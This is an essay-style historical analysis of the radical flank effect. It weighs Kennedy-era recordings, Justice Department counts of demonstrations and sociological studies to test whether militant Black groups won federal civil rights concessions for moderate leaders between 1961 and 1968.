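# Federal concessions to moderate civil rights leaders under pressure from militant groups in the 1960s

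## The claim and the organizations involved

Between 1961 and 1968 the United States government took most of the steps that ended legal racial segregation in the South. President John F. Kennedy took office in January 1961, and Lyndon B. Johnson succeeded him after his assassination in November 1963. The two presidents sent marshals and troops against white mobs, put civil rights bills before Congress and met with the heads of the national civil rights organizations. Congress passed the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which banned segregation in hotels and restaurants and discrimination in employment, the Voting Rights Act of 1965, and a housing law in 1968.

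One popular explanation of these gains is that militant Black groups frightened the government into dealing with the moderate ones. In the simplest version, Martin Luther King Jr., the Baptist minister who led the best-known protest campaigns, at first struck most white Americans as too radical. Then Malcolm X, the spokesman of a Black separatist group called the Nation of Islam, entered the debate, and King began to look reasonable. The Conversation's *How Bill McKibben's radical idea of fossil-fuel divestment transformed the climate debate* used this version to explain a climate campaigner's influence.

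Later movements like the story because, if it is true, a group whose tactics the public dislikes can still help its cause by benefiting its more respectable allies. But campaigners do not all draw the same lesson. A climate commentator in The Hill recalled that sit-ins at segregated businesses had seemed radical to the mainstream civil rights movement, whose leaders then embraced the tactic while Black churches supplied resources and support. In that account the moderates gained by associating with the radicals, whereas in the King and Malcolm X account they gained by looking different from them. Both can be true of different years, but a campaigner cannot easily apply both lessons at once. Jacquelyn Dowd Hall, in *The Long Civil Rights Movement and the Political Uses of the Past*, called the forms in which Americans remember the movement "powerful, dangerous, and hotly contested", a description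 that fits this story.

### The radical flank effect

Sociologists call what the story describes a radical flank effect, which is the effect that a movement's more radical groups have on its moderate groups. The effect is positive when the moderates gain and negative when they suffer for what the radicals do.

The phrase "radical flank" comes from Jo Freeman, a political scientist who had done civil rights work in Alabama and Mississippi. She used it in *The Politics of Women's Liberation* (1975) for revolutionary women's groups "against which other feminist organizations and individuals could appear respectable". *Do Contemporaneous Armed Challenges Affect the Outcomes of Mass Nonviolent Campaigns?* (Chenoweth and Schock 2015) reports that Freeman concluded lesbian and socialist feminists had strengthened the bargaining position of the National Organization for Women (NOW). In a later essay,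 Freeman (1978) described a division of labor in which one group applies pressure and another conciliates, and neither has to answer for what the other does. Yet she distrusted the labels "reformist" and "radical". Freeman (1975) wrote that NOW began as "an NAACP for women" and was called reformist, but that some "reformist" groups had platforms that would have changed society beyond recognition, while many "radical" groups spent their time on education.

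The sociologist Herbert Haines coined the full term and made the first systematic study of the effect. His 1984 article covered the funding of civil rights organizations, and his 1988 book, *Black Radicals and the Civil Rights Mainstream*, extended the argument to legislation. Others had already suggested in the early 1970s that Black Power had made the public more willing to accept nonviolent protest. Black Power was the turn after 1966 toward Black self-determination and away from integration and strict nonviolence. Haines was arguing against the then more common view that militants had set off a white backlash that hurt everyone in the movement.

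In *Radical Flank Effects*, Haines defined a group as radical to the degree that the relevant audience denies legitimacy to its aims, language and tactics. Chenoweth and Schock distinguished between objections to a group's methods, to the amount of change it wants, and to its rhetoric and unwillingness to compromise. The Nation of Islam was radical in its goal of racial separation and in its language, but its members mostly stayed away from sit-ins and marches. In 1961, the Congress of Racial Equality (CORE) shared the oldest organizations' goal of integration, but its methods alarmed officials.

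A radical flank might help moderates in two main ways. Radicals can make the moderates seem mild by contrast, or they can create a disorder that the authorities resolve by settling with the moderates. Radicals can also do harm by discrediting the whole movement, bringing repression down on all of it, frightening off participants or driving away outside supporters. Robnett, Glasser and Trammell (2015), in *Waves of Contention*, concluded that the effect depends considerably on timing and repression. They found no benefit from a radical flank before or at the peak of a wave of protest if the state was repressing it heavily. Moderates gained by keeping their distance from radicals where repression was absent, and once the peak or the concessions had passed.

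### Sympathy, money and concessions

Militant groups could bring the moderates more public sympathy, more money, or more concessions from government. Writers on the subject often do not distinguish between these effects.

The cleanest evidence is about sympathy. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, ran two online experiments with 2,772 people, one about animal rights and one about the climate. Each participant first read about a group whose agenda and tactics the researchers varied. In the animal rights version its activists either held peaceful marches and teach-ins or blocked traffic and doused delivery trucks with animal blood. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group. Average support for the moderate group was 5.25 among people who had first read about radical tactics and 5.01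 among the rest; in the climate experiment, on a different scale, the figures were 73.2 and 69.3. A radical agenda without radical tactics did little. These are small differences, and the researchers grant that reading about two groups in quick succession favors a contrast effect. Nor does a sympathetic reader pass a law. Shortly before the Civil Rights Act passed, 74 percent of Americans told Gallup that mass demonstrations by Black people were more likely to hurt their cause than to help it. (Disliking the demonstrations is not the same as opposing the bill, of course.)

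Haines relied mainly on data about organizations' "exogenous income", his term for money from outside supporters such as individuals, foundations, churches, unions, companies and government. He read a rise in the moderates' income as a sign that the radicals were helping them. But a rise in donations does not show that the president made concessions. Chenoweth and Schock object that funding and attention are intermediate goals, which research on flanks has often treated as final outcomes.

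A concession here means something of value that officials had withheld and then granted: a bill, an order, an appointment, protection, money or regular access. Few studies of radical flanks measure anything like this. McCammon, Bergner and Arch (2015) do so in *Are You One of Those Women?*, on the campaign for an Equal Legal Rights Amendment in Texas from the late 1950s to the early 1970s. They found that conflict inside the women's movement helped, because moderates could publicly separate themselves from the radicals and so win a hearing from politicians. But in an older and broader study, reported by Chenoweth and Schock, the sociologist William Gamson drew a random sample of 53 American protest groups active between 1800 and 1945 and found that a more militant organization in the same field did not make the less militant ones more likely to succeed. Gamson's sample ends well before the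 1960s, but his result suggests that Texas may not be typical.

### Four links

For militants to have won concessions for moderates from the Kennedy and Johnson administrations, four things must have happened, in this order:

1. Militant groups grew.
2. Officials noticed the growth and feared it.
3. Officials came to value the moderate leaders more because of that fear.
4. Officials granted the moderates something they would otherwise have withheld.

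The growth of militant groups is the easiest part of the claim to check. Membership, chapters, arrests and newspaper coverage are all evidence of it, and it has to come before the concession. People sometimes get this order wrong. *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions* (Morgan, 1990), a review of Haines's book, summarized his argument as one about laws that Congress passed in response to groups "like the Black Muslims and the Black Panthers". The laws it then lists date from 1964 and 1965, but the Black Panther Party began in October 1966, so it could not have prompted them.

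The best evidence that officials feared the militants is what they told one another privately at the time, in recorded meetings, memoranda and telephone calls. Public warnings are weaker evidence, because a president who wants a bill has every reason to tell Congress that riots will follow without it, whether or not he fears them. Memoirs are weaker still, because their writers know which groups later became famous. If officials discussed civil rights privately at length and never mentioned the militants, that would count heavily against the claim.

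Officials who fear militants may conclude that the whole movement is dangerous and treat its leaders accordingly, which is the negative effect. In October 1963 Attorney General Robert Kennedy approved FBI wiretaps on King while the administration was also working with him. Evidence of a preference for moderates therefore has to be comparative. It would show officials naming a moderate leader as the alternative to someone worse, and then giving that leader more access or protection than before.

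The hardest part of the claim to establish is that officials would not have made the concessions otherwise. A bill they had already drafted, or an order they had already promised, is not a concession to militant pressure, even if a riot occurs the week before the signing. It would help to have evidence that officials refused a demand on a known date and granted it after militant groups gained ground, along with some record of officials linking the grant to those gains. Archives rarely contain all of this evidence for a single case.

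Moderate success can also cause radicalism. Simpson and colleagues point out that a faction may turn radical because a moderate rival is gaining public support, and an observer could later mistakenly credit the radicals with the moderates' success. In the 1960s, federal decisions also made some activists militant. At the 1964 Democratic convention in Atlantic City, workers from the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee (SNCC) tried and failed to have the Mississippi Freedom Democratic Party seated in place of the state's all-white delegation. New Politics' *On SNCC's 60th Anniversary* counts that failure among the experiences that convinced many SNCC workers that conventional politics led nowhere. The refusal to seat the party thus helped produce the Black Power of 1966, and a history that starts in that year leaves out this cause.

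### The organizations, from moderate to radical

Haines ranked seven organizations. He put the National Urban League at the moderate end. Founded in 1910, it worked for jobs and social services, largely through contacts with employers. Whitney Young took charge in 1961 and made it more assertive without losing its white members. The National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), founded in 1909, came next and was the largest of the seven. Under Roy Wilkins, it relied on lawsuits, lobbying and a network of local branches. The NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund, despite its name, had been a separate organization of lawyers since 1957. The Southern Regional Council was an interracial research body in Atlanta.

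The Southern Christian Leadership Conference (SCLC), CORE and SNCC took their protests to the streets. King and other ministers formed SCLC in 1957, after the Montgomery bus boycott. It specialized in direct action, meaning protest that disrupts normal business, such as sit-ins, marches and boycotts. Pacifists had founded CORE in 1942, and James Farmer led it in the early 1960s. SNCC, the most radical of the three, grew out of the student sit-ins that started in Greensboro, North Carolina, on February 1, 1960. Clayborne Carson writes in *African-American Leadership and Mass Mobilization* that SCLC, CORE and the NAACP all offered the students guidance, but the students insisted on local groups under their own leaders. SNCC, which they founded that April, aimed to help local movements rather than direct them.

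The ranking is rough. Morgan could not tell how Haines had chosen the seven organizations, and it is a little odd to place a research council on the radical side of the NAACP. Leaders from the two halves also worked together, as when Farmer and SNCC's chairman, John Lewis, helped organize the 1963 March on Washington with Wilkins and Young.

Haines's income figures leave out two groups central to the popular story, the Nation of Islam and the Black Panther Party. The Nation of Islam, a religious movement under Elijah Muhammad, preached Black separation and self-defense, and Malcolm X was its best-known minister until he broke with it in March 1964. Huey Newton and Bobby Seale started the Black Panther Party in Oakland, California, and first drew attention with armed patrols that followed the police. Morgan supposed that Haines left both groups out because he lacked reliable data. Haines's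 argument still treats these groups, which whites are said to have feared most, as a cause.

"Established organizations" are the national bodies that officials dealt with regularly, above all the NAACP, the Urban League and, from 1963, SCLC. "Militant groups" are those that officials at the time saw as more threatening. Which groups counted as militant kept changing. In May 1961 they included the Freedom Riders, Black and white volunteers who rode interstate buses into the South to challenge segregation. CORE organized the first ride and gave up after white mobs attacked the riders, but student militants carried on. By the time of Black Power, in 1966, SNCC and CORE were the groups that alarmed Washington, although both had begun as nonviolent organizations.

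Martin Luther King Jr. came to be seen as a moderate and then lost that standing. In 1962, when he was marching and going to jail in Albany, Georgia, many whites considered him a radical, and the older civil rights organizations had mixed feelings about street protest. By May 1963, after rioting in Birmingham, Alabama, officials in Washington saw him as the moderate alternative. His Birmingham campaign was more disruptive than the one in Albany, but officials were now comparing him with more militant forces. The Harvard Crimson's *Negroes Essentially Conservative, Most Prefer King* reported a 1966 television interview in which Daniel Patrick Moynihan, a scholar who had served in the Kennedy and Johnson administrations, still made that comparison. Moynihan said that King had far more Black support than the advocates of Black Power and that his approach suited a conservative Black political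 tradition. He allowed that King was a radical on civil rights, and asked who would be one if King were not. A year later King was publicly attacking the Vietnam War, and the Johnson White House no longer treated him as a partner.

Riots should be considered separately from militant organizations. A militant organization has leaders and a program, but a riot has neither, so officials cannot bargain with it and can only guess at what would prevent the next one. The rioters in Birmingham on the night of May 11, 1963, were local Black residents reacting to bombs that had gone off at the home of King's brother and at the motel where King had been staying. They were not acting for the Nation of Islam or anyone else. If fear of such nights led to concessions, disorder helped the moderates, which is a version of the crisis route. That would not be evidence that growing militant *groups* helped them.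 Officials regularly confused riots with the work of militant groups, partly because many of them suspected agitators behind every riot. The word "extremists" in documents from the period sometimes refers to the Ku Klux Klan, so it is worth checking whom the writer meant.

### Timeline, 1961 to 1968

| Date | Protest and militancy | Federal action |
|---|---|---|
| 1961 | May: mobs attack the Freedom Riders in Alabama; students continue the rides | May: Kennedy sends marshals to Montgomery. September: regulators ban segregation in interstate bus travel |
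| 1962 | King's campaign in Albany ends without desegregation | Autumn: troops enforce the admission of James Meredith, a Black student, to the University of Mississippi |
| 1963 | April–May: Birmingham campaign and riot. August: March on Washington | June: Kennedy proposes a broad civil rights bill |
| 1964 | March: Malcolm X leaves the Nation of Islam. July: riot in Harlem. August: Atlantic City convention | June: the Senate votes to end the filibuster, the unlimited debate that was blocking the bill. July 2: Johnson signs the Civil Rights Act |
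| 1965 | February: gunmen kill Malcolm X. March: Selma marches for voting rights. August 11: riot begins in Watts, Los Angeles | August 6: Johnson signs the Voting Rights Act |
| 1966 | June: SNCC's Stokely Carmichael popularizes the slogan "Black Power". October: Black Panther Party forms | September: a new civil rights bill dies in the Senate |
| 1967 | July: riots in Newark and Detroit | July: Johnson sends troops to Detroit and appoints a commission on the riots |
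| 1968 | April 4: a gunman kills King; riots break out in more than 100 cities | April 11: Johnson signs a fair housing law that also makes it a federal crime to cross state lines to incite a riot |

The two largest laws, the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and the Voting Rights Act of 1965, came before Black Power, the Black Panthers and most of the rioting. The Watts riot began five days after the Voting Rights Act was signed. For 1964 and 1965, the claim therefore has to rest on pressure from the Nation of Islam, more impatient students and local crowds. In 1966, when militancy was growing fastest, the Senate let a civil rights bill die. The 1968 housing law is hard to reconcile with the view that riots only hurt the cause, but it also included an anti-riot criminal penalty.

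### Rival explanations

Several other forces were at work in the same years, and any of them might explain a concession just as well.

The closest alternative explanation is that nonviolent mass disruption won the concessions. Sit-ins, boycotts and full jails created problems that officials wanted to end, and SCLC, by then supposedly moderate, was organizing much of this disruption. If Washington made concessions to stop King's own campaign, it was engaged in ordinary bargaining with the people causing the disruption, and pressure from militant groups was not the reason. Records can settle whether officials were worried about what King would do next, as this explanation implies, or about who would replace him, as the radical flank claim implies.

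Disruption also cost businesses money. During the Birmingham boycott, some downtown stores lost as much as half their sales, and the city's business leaders agreed to desegregate before Kennedy proposed his civil rights bill. If such losses were decisive, we would expect merchants to have conceded before politicians did, and concessions to have come in the places where shops depended on Black customers.

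The extremism that helped the movement may have been that of white segregationists rather than black militants. Televised pictures of police dogs and fire hoses turned on young marchers could have won sympathy for the movement without any help from Malcolm X.

Presidents also had electoral reasons to support civil rights. In *The Cold War in Black America, 1945-1954*, Marable traced the growing leverage of northern Black voters and credited them with Franklin Roosevelt's margin of victory in eight states in 1944, including Michigan. A president who wanted those votes might have sought a civil rights law even in a year without unrest. But as his aide Arthur Schlesinger remembered it, Kennedy expected in 1963 that his bill would lose him more votes than it gained. The Cold War was another motive, because segregation embarrassed the United States abroad while it competed with the Soviet Union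 for the friendship of newly independent countries in Africa and Asia. If this influenced officials, their papers should be full of foreign newspapers and diplomats' complaints. Riots also make bad headlines abroad, so this motive cannot always be separated from concern about unrest.

The moderates had also lobbied for themselves for decades. Haines noted that the laws of 1964 and 1965 met old demands of the NAACP and the Urban League, such as integrated schools and protected voting rights, and he inferred that officials had chosen moderate demands over radical ones. A simpler explanation could also fit, which is that years of lobbying eventually worked. Timing is the best way to distinguish the two explanations. Concessions won by lobbying should come when there are enough votes to pass them, while those won through pressure from militants should come when officials are alarmed. In the summer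 of 1963, the administration was alarmed but did not yet have the votes.

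## Kennedy's recordings and Justice Department papers, 1961 to 1963

Kennedy secretly taped meetings and telephone calls from the summer of 1962 until his death, so historians can hear some of what officials said about civil rights in private. Memoranda from the Justice Department, whose lawyers handled each crisis in the South, go back to 1961. Many are from the files of Burke Marshall, the assistant attorney general for civil rights. According to *Civil Rights During the Kennedy Administration Part 2* (2021), a guide to his papers, Marshall had more day-to-day responsibility for civil rights than anyone else in the administration.

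The tapes have gaps because Kennedy switched the machines on himself, and no recording exists for June 11, 1963, the day he announced his civil rights bill. The sound is also often poor. In *The Papers of John Fitzgerald Kennedy*, the archivist Suzanne Forbes (1994) warned that listeners vary widely in what they hear on the tapes, and the Kennedy Library stopped transcribing meetings in 1983 for that reason. Researchers at the University of Virginia's Miller Center have since published transcripts and summaries. *Inside the Kennedy White House, 1963*, by one of those researchers, the historian Kent Germany, covers that year's civil rights tapes in order.

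### Caution in 1961 and 1962

For two years Kennedy took small steps on civil rights. Germany lists an order on housing, some minor legislative proposals, a few school desegregation lawsuits and an effort to desegregate facilities near military bases. Kennedy had promised in 1960 to ban discrimination in housing with "a stroke of a pen", but he did not sign the order until November 1962. The biographer Larry Tye writes in HistoryNet that Kennedy took so long that protesters mailed him hundreds of fountain pens. The order fits the definition of a concession, since Kennedy withheld it and then granted it, but the pen protest was hardly a threat from militants.

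The Freedom Riders, who were the alarming group of 1961, got a worse bargain. To get them out of Alabama, Kennedy made a deal with Mississippi, whose officials would protect the riders from mobs for long enough to arrest them. In return, Germany writes, the state could expect little pressure from the federal regulators of interstate travel. (The regulators banned segregation on interstate buses that September anyway, so the riders may have won later what the deal denied them in May.)

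Meanwhile the administration tried to steer the protesters toward voter registration and lawsuits. Robert Kennedy often said the aim was to "get them into the courts and out of the streets". Lawsuits were the NAACP's specialty, so officials already preferred the moderates' methods in 1961, when the groups that worried them were CORE and SNCC, which were both nonviolent and favored integration.

But the administration's preference for the moderates gained them little. In his report on 1962, held by the Civil Rights Digital Library, Robert Kennedy called it "a year of great progress in civil rights". Roy Wilkins of the NAACP thought it "perhaps the lowest moment for the civil rights movement" of the Kennedy years. The sociologists Andrews and Gaby (2015) quote his remark in *Local Protest and Federal Policy* to show how little anyone then expected from Washington. For two years the administration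 wanted protesters off the streets and preferred the moderates, but it still did not propose a major civil rights law. To explain the bill of June 1963, we need to identify what changed that spring.

### Birmingham, May 3 to May 12, 1963

At the start of May, officials were still saying they had no power to intervene in Birmingham. On May 3, after police had arrested hundreds of marchers, many of them children, Robert Kennedy issued a statement. *RFK Speaks Out on Birmingham*, from Real Time 1960s, a website that retells the decade's news day by day, summarizes the statement. Kennedy said that refusing equal rights "makes increasing turmoil inevitable", but he questioned the timing of the protests because voters had just elected a new city government that wanted to solve the problem.

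The next day the president met twenty members of Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal pressure group. The Miller Center's *Meetings* describes the session as a pitch for his legislative record. The New York Sun's *New Tape Shows a Different Side of JFK* reports that he fumed when one of them brought up that morning's newspaper photograph of a police dog attacking a Black teenager. At a news conference on May 8, Kennedy said that without a violation of federal law or other ground for jurisdiction, his government had concentrated on getting the two sides to settle.

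Twelve days later his advisers agreed that the country needed a new law. Several things happened in the short period before this change of mind. On May 10 Marshall brokered an agreement between Birmingham's Black leaders and its merchants. Late on May 11 bombers targeted King and his brother, and a riot followed.

On the afternoon of May 12 the president was back from Camp David and looking at photographs of the damage. The recording of the meeting, which JFK Library's *Meetings* lists as 64 minutes long, opens with a short discussion of Cuba. By Germany's account, Kennedy wondered on the tape whether Black Muslims, the newspapers' name for the Nation of Islam, could have set off the explosions. His brother thought that unlikely. The question shows that Kennedy had the group in mind as possible suspects, but not that he worried it was winning followers. It was also an odd guess, since the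 bombs were aimed at Black leaders in a city where white supremacists had been bombing Black homes for years.

Marshall's contribution bears more directly on the radical flank claim. He worried that if the agreement of May 10 fell apart, "the Negroes will become uncontrollable". He evidently thought that the Black leaders who had signed it could restrain their followers only while they had something to show for their restraint. In private, then, an official gave fear of what would come after the moderates as a reason to protect a deal with them. But he feared a crowd, and does not seem to have had a rival organization in mind. Crowds of angry residents had been in the streets the night before.

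The administration then acted to protect the agreement. Kennedy's *Radio and Television Remarks Following Renewal of Racial Strife in Birmingham* (1963), broadcast at nine that evening, promised not to let "a few extremists on either side" sabotage it, and asked citizens of both races to meet the standard that their "responsible leaders" had set. He sent Marshall back to the city, moved riot-trained troops to bases nearby and began preparing to take control of the Alabama National Guard. Marshall had been working in Birmingham before the riot, but the troop movements came only after it. But Kennedy could have used the troops against Black rioters as easily as against white bombers, and he ultimately kept them out of the city. By referring to "extremists on either side", he treated the bombers and the people who threw bricks in response as the same kind of problem.

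### The Alabama editors and Malcolm X's reply

On May 14 the Kennedys made their case to a group of visiting Alabama newspaper editors. According to Real Time 1960s' *President and Attorney General Meet with Alabama Newspaper Editors*, the president suggested that if moderate, nonviolent efforts such as King's failed, groups such as the Black Muslims might gain an opening and violence could easily follow. Robert Kennedy met the editors separately and also presented King's movement as the moderate alternative to the extremists.

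This comes close to a full statement of the radical flank argument, from the two men best placed to act on it. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the president's words reached the public through several editors' later accounts and because he wanted the editors to help calm white Alabama. Many of their readers loathed King, and the most promising way to make him acceptable to them was to mention someone they would loathe more. At least one guest saw that Kennedy was trying to persuade them. Robert Bryan, the publisher of the Cullman County Times-Democrat, found him charming and added, "He's a salesman."

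Still, the warning to the editors probably reflected a real worry, which the Kennedys also put to practical use. The president had raised the Black Muslims two days earlier in a closed meeting where he had nobody to persuade, and ten days later his brother asked a private gathering why so many Black people were drawn to Malcolm X.

Malcolm X answered within days. *Malcolm X Scores Kennedy on Racial Policy* (M. S. Handler, 1963), published in the New York Times on May 17, reported that Malcolm X considered Kennedy "wrong because his motivation is wrong". The objection makes sense only if the president's fear was genuine. A president who wanted justice for Black people in Birmingham because they were owed it would not have needed to bring up the Black Muslims. Malcolm X also had his own reasons for saying this, since his organization could benefit if people believed that the president was afraid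 of it.

### Wilkins, King and Baldwin

If fear of militants made officials value the moderates more, the tape of May 20 should show it, because Kennedy and his advisers spent that meeting discussing Black leaders and ideas for a bill. Germany's heading for the tape is a line from it, "The trouble with King is everybody thinks he's our boy." After Birmingham, any disruption that King caused looked like the administration's doing. The administration found it useful to mention him to Alabama editors, but being seen as his sponsor was a liability. Much of the discussion concerned information that Robert Kennedy had collected from Dick Gregory, a Black comedian and activist, and at one point he reported that Wilkins "hates Martin Luther King". The remark may have been only gossip, but it shows that officials did not think of the established organizations as a united body they could simply reward.

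A small concession from the same week had a different origin, because it came about after white businessmen in Birmingham embarrassed the administration. When the administration pressed them to hire Black workers, they answered that the federal government hardly hired any itself in Alabama. At a cabinet meeting on May 21, Robert Kennedy described how close the city had come to "a real war". The head of the Civil Service Commission then reported on Black employment across the executive branch, and a hurried program to improve it followed.

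On May 24, at Robert Kennedy's request, the novelist James Baldwin brought a group of Black artists, academics and activists to Kennedy's father's apartment in New York. Tye says that the attorney general wanted to know why rage was growing in the northern ghettos and why the mainstream leaders could not or would not quell it. He left out King and the heads of the NAACP and the Urban League because he wanted to hear frank criticism of them. His doubts fit poorly with the radical flank theory, which holds that the government made concessions to moderates because they could quell militant anger. The growth of militancy had made Kennedy doubt that they could.

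Robert Kennedy began by listing what the administration had done, and reminded his guests that an election was eighteen months away and that southern Democrats were in revolt. Then he asked why so many Black people were turning to Malcolm X. Jerome Smith, a 24-year-old CORE worker whom white mobs had beaten badly on the Freedom Rides, told him that the danger was not Malcolm X but that Smith himself and others who believed in nonviolence were losing hope. Smith said that he would shoot back if the police came at him again with guns, dogs and hoses, and that he would never fight for the United States in Cuba or Vietnam. Lorraine Hansberry, the playwright, told Kennedy that Smith was the only person in the room he should listen to. Kennedy's face was flushed with anger.

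The president heard about it by telephone the next day and passed the story on to his defense secretary, Robert McNamara. The machine caught only the president's side of the call. "The night's event was two hours, disaster," he reported. (Tye puts it at about three.)

Two later remarks by Robert Kennedy suggest different effects of the meeting. He complained about Baldwin's friends to Arthur Schlesinger, the historian on the White House staff, saying, "You can't talk to them the way you can talk to Martin Luther King" or Roy Wilkins. This was the contrast effect in a single official, since an evening with angrier people had improved his opinion of men he had deliberately not invited. But after brooding for a few days, he told friends that in Smith's place he might feel the same way about the country. Tye believes that the meeting changed Kennedy, and Kenneth Clark, the psychologist who was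 there, eventually agreed. If they are right, the militant in the room influenced Kennedy directly, without a moderate as an intermediary.

Baldwin and others had urged that the president address the nation on civil rights, and Baldwin complained to the New York Times that the attorney general "didn't get the point". Eighteen days later the president gave such a speech. But the request alone cannot explain it. By then, Alabama's governor, George Wallace, had stood in a university doorway to keep two Black students out, which gave the president a reason and an occasion to speak.

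The advisers met again on June 1, this time with Vice President Johnson, the secretary of health, education and welfare, and the commissioner of education, according to Miller Center's *Meetings*. They discussed the wording of a ban on segregation in businesses open to the public, and Robert Kennedy again spoke of getting protesters into the courts and out of the streets. In 1961 the phrase had meant steering people toward lawsuits under existing laws. Now the administration was planning a new law they could sue under, a much larger offer. He wanted to reduce all street protest, including King's. Germany's summaries of the May 20 and June 1 meetings refer to votes in Congress, the Justice Department's workload and demonstrations. The Black Muslims do not appear in either, though short summaries of long meetings leave out a great deal.

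### What changed between February and June

The administration had already sent Congress civil rights proposals on February 28, before the Birmingham campaign. Comparing them with the June bill shows what the administration added that spring. Kennedy announced the bill on television on June 11 and sent the details to Congress eight days later.

| Subject | February 28 proposals | June bill |
|---|---|---|
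| Hotels, restaurants, theaters and shops | Weak limits on discrimination, in areas under federal control | A ban on discrimination by private businesses open to the public |
| Schools | Modest measures to speed desegregation | Power for the attorney general to start desegregation lawsuits |
| Voting | Relatively weak measures to raise Black registration in the South | New federal controls on the requirements that states set for voters |
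| Jobs | Limits on discrimination, in areas under federal control | Vague commitments to limit discrimination, and more job training |
| Local racial disputes | No mediation service | A Community Relations Service to mediate |

The June bill also included a cautious warning against discrimination in the use of federal funds. Its biggest additions were the ban on segregated businesses and the attorney general's power to sue over schools, but it added little on jobs.

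Andrews and Gaby report that the great majority of demonstrations that summer targeted public accommodations, the legal term for businesses such as restaurants, hotels and theaters. So the administration moved furthest on what the demonstrators were asking for. The Nation of Islam wanted separation and had no interest in integrating these businesses. If fear of the Nation of Islam led officials to back the bill, they responded by making concessions to a different group, as radical flank theory would predict. But ordinary bargaining with the demonstrators could have produced the same bill without any threat from the Nation of Islam.

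Kennedy soon learned that the proposal would hurt him politically. On June 12 the House majority leader, Carl Albert, telephoned to explain why the House had just voted down money for a program to help depressed areas, most of them white communities in Appalachia. The two men blamed Republicans and southern Democrats who resented the program's desegregation rules. Medgar Evers of the NAACP had been shot dead in Mississippi only hours earlier. Kennedy explained his own position by saying that "events are making our problems", and the events he went on to name were shootings by white men.

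### What the White House refused

Participants in the May 20 meeting rejected two ideas that would have made the bill much stronger. One was a permanent federal commission with power over discrimination in hiring. Black leaders had wanted one for a generation. In 1941, Franklin Roosevelt had persuaded A. Philip Randolph, the head of the sleeping car porters' union, to call off a march on Washington by creating a temporary Fair Employment Practices Committee. Kennedy's advisers had little enthusiasm for reviving it because they expected Republicans and conservative southern Democrats to vote against it. When Randolph pressed Kennedy about jobs again on August 28, after leading the 1963 march on Washington, Kennedy talked about education instead.

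The other rejected idea was called Title III, after a section that senators had struck from an earlier civil rights bill. (The June bill's own Title III dealt only with schools.) The rejected proposal would have let the Justice Department sue over civil rights violations in general. Robert Kennedy objected that it would doom the bill in Congress and that, if it passed, the cases would overwhelm his department. He may have been right on both counts. For activists in the Deep South, it might also have been the most useful power on the list, because it would have let federal lawyers act against the kind of police conduct that Kennedy had said in May he could not address.

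In October the White House went further and worked to defeat a stronger bill. Liberal Democrats on the House Judiciary Committee had written a version that went well beyond the administration's. Kennedy needed about 60 Republican votes in the House to make up for the southern Democrats he would lose, and the liberal version threatened his understanding with William McCulloch of Ohio, the committee's senior Republican. On October 28 he asked Chicago's mayor, Richard Daley, to secure the vote of one wavering Democrat. Daley assured him that the congressman would vote for "any goddamned thing you want", but the congressman did not vote as promised. The next day Kennedy met with the congressional leaders to count votes again. The committee then passed a bill that the administration could support, and he telephoned the House Republican leader, Charles Halleck, to thank him.

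These recordings date from six weeks after the bombing of the Sixteenth Street Baptist Church in Birmingham, which killed four girls and set off more disorder in the city. If alarm about Black anger had decided how much the administration would give, Kennedy should have been more willing to back the stronger bill that October. On the tapes he counts Republican votes instead, and the need for those votes explains his refusals better than fear does. He expected the liberal version to die on the House floor, and a moderate leader could reasonably prefer a weaker law to none. His refusals did not last, since Congress later put an employment commission and the power to cut off federal funds into the act that Johnson signed.

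### The Justice Department counts demonstrations

Andrews and Gaby asked how protests aimed at local shops and city councils came to influence a president. They combined counts of federal actions on race, counts of Black protests reported in the New York Times, the histories of two local campaigns, and Justice Department memoranda from 1963. They read the memoranda to see whether officials thought the movement was widespread, disruptive, and likely to last, and whether they considered its complaints fair.

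Most measures of federal activity rose from 1962 to 1963. Executive orders on race went from two to six, presidential statements from six to 22 and congressional hearings from 17 to 25, but presidential speeches fell from eight to two. Andrews and Gaby point out that a count of laws is a poor measure of federal action, since the employment section of the 1964 act mattered more than everything Congress had passed on the subject in the previous thirty years.

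In newspaper counts of protests, no month of 1963 equals February or March 1960, when the lunch counter sit-ins began. But 1963 was different because protest stayed high through the spring and summer, and many campaigns ran at once, in places such as Danville, Virginia; Greenville, South Carolina; Jackson, Mississippi; and Savannah, Georgia. Officials could not send Marshall to all of these cities at once. Andrews and Gaby cite an account in which Robert Kennedy studies a map with pins marking a growing number of trouble spots, and concludes that the government could not go on running around the country like firemen putting out brush fires.

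The Justice Department began its own count that May and recorded 978 demonstrations between May 20 and August 8. Andrews and Gaby's article places them "in 29 cities and in 36 states", but 29 cities cannot be spread across 36 states, so the number of cities is most likely missing a digit. By the end of the year the department had counted 2,062 demonstrations since mid-May, in 315 cities and 40 states, excluding the March on Washington.

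The Southern Regional Council, the Atlanta research body that Haines included among his seven organizations, published an independent tally on December 31 that gives a rough check on the federal total. *Civil Rights* (1963) estimated that 930 demonstrations took place in at least 115 cities in eleven southern states over the whole year. It also reported more than 20,000 arrests, 35 bombings and ten deaths connected with the protests. If the council and the department counted in roughly the same way, more than half of the demonstrations in the federal total took place outside those eleven states. That assumption is very uncertain, because neither figure comes with a definition of a demonstration. But the result fits Kennedy's remark to the governor of Louisiana on June 3 that the demonstrations were "moving up north". Kennedy had reason to notice this, because he hoped to win northern cities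 in 1964.

None of these totals measures the growth of militant groups, because they count a picket line by the NAACP's youth council and a sit-in by SNCC together. Marshall's files held more detailed material, such as the 66 pages of memoranda based on FBI reports that ProQuest's *Demonstrations* (1963) describes for August alone. But the department tallied demonstrations for the attorney general, and most of them were peaceful and sought integration.

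Fayetteville, North Carolina, one of the two towns that Andrews and Gaby describe, gives an idea of what officials were counting. On May 18, 225 students from a Black college picketed downtown businesses. Four days later a thousand people marched. The mayor said he favored desegregation but would not force it on any business. The protests resumed in June. White onlookers clashed with the demonstrators, and the police used tear gas on both groups and arrested 140 people on one day. By July 12, 50 of the 200 marchers were soldiers from the nearby base. A week later the local NAACP and the mayor's biracial committee reached an agreement that ended the protests, and by October most of the town's restaurants and hotels served Black customers. The Nation of Islam does not appear in this account. The NAACP, supposedly at the moderate end of the movement, had told the mayor that his "time has run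 out".

Andrews and Gaby conclude that officials decided to seek a law because protest was so widespread and persistent. The Justice Department had tried to handle crises one at a time, then to coax businesses into desegregating voluntarily, and its lawyers learned from experience that neither would be enough. The strongest evidence is a year-end report in which the department counted progress in 69 percent of southern cities and argued that the lack of any in the other 31 percent proved the need for legislation.

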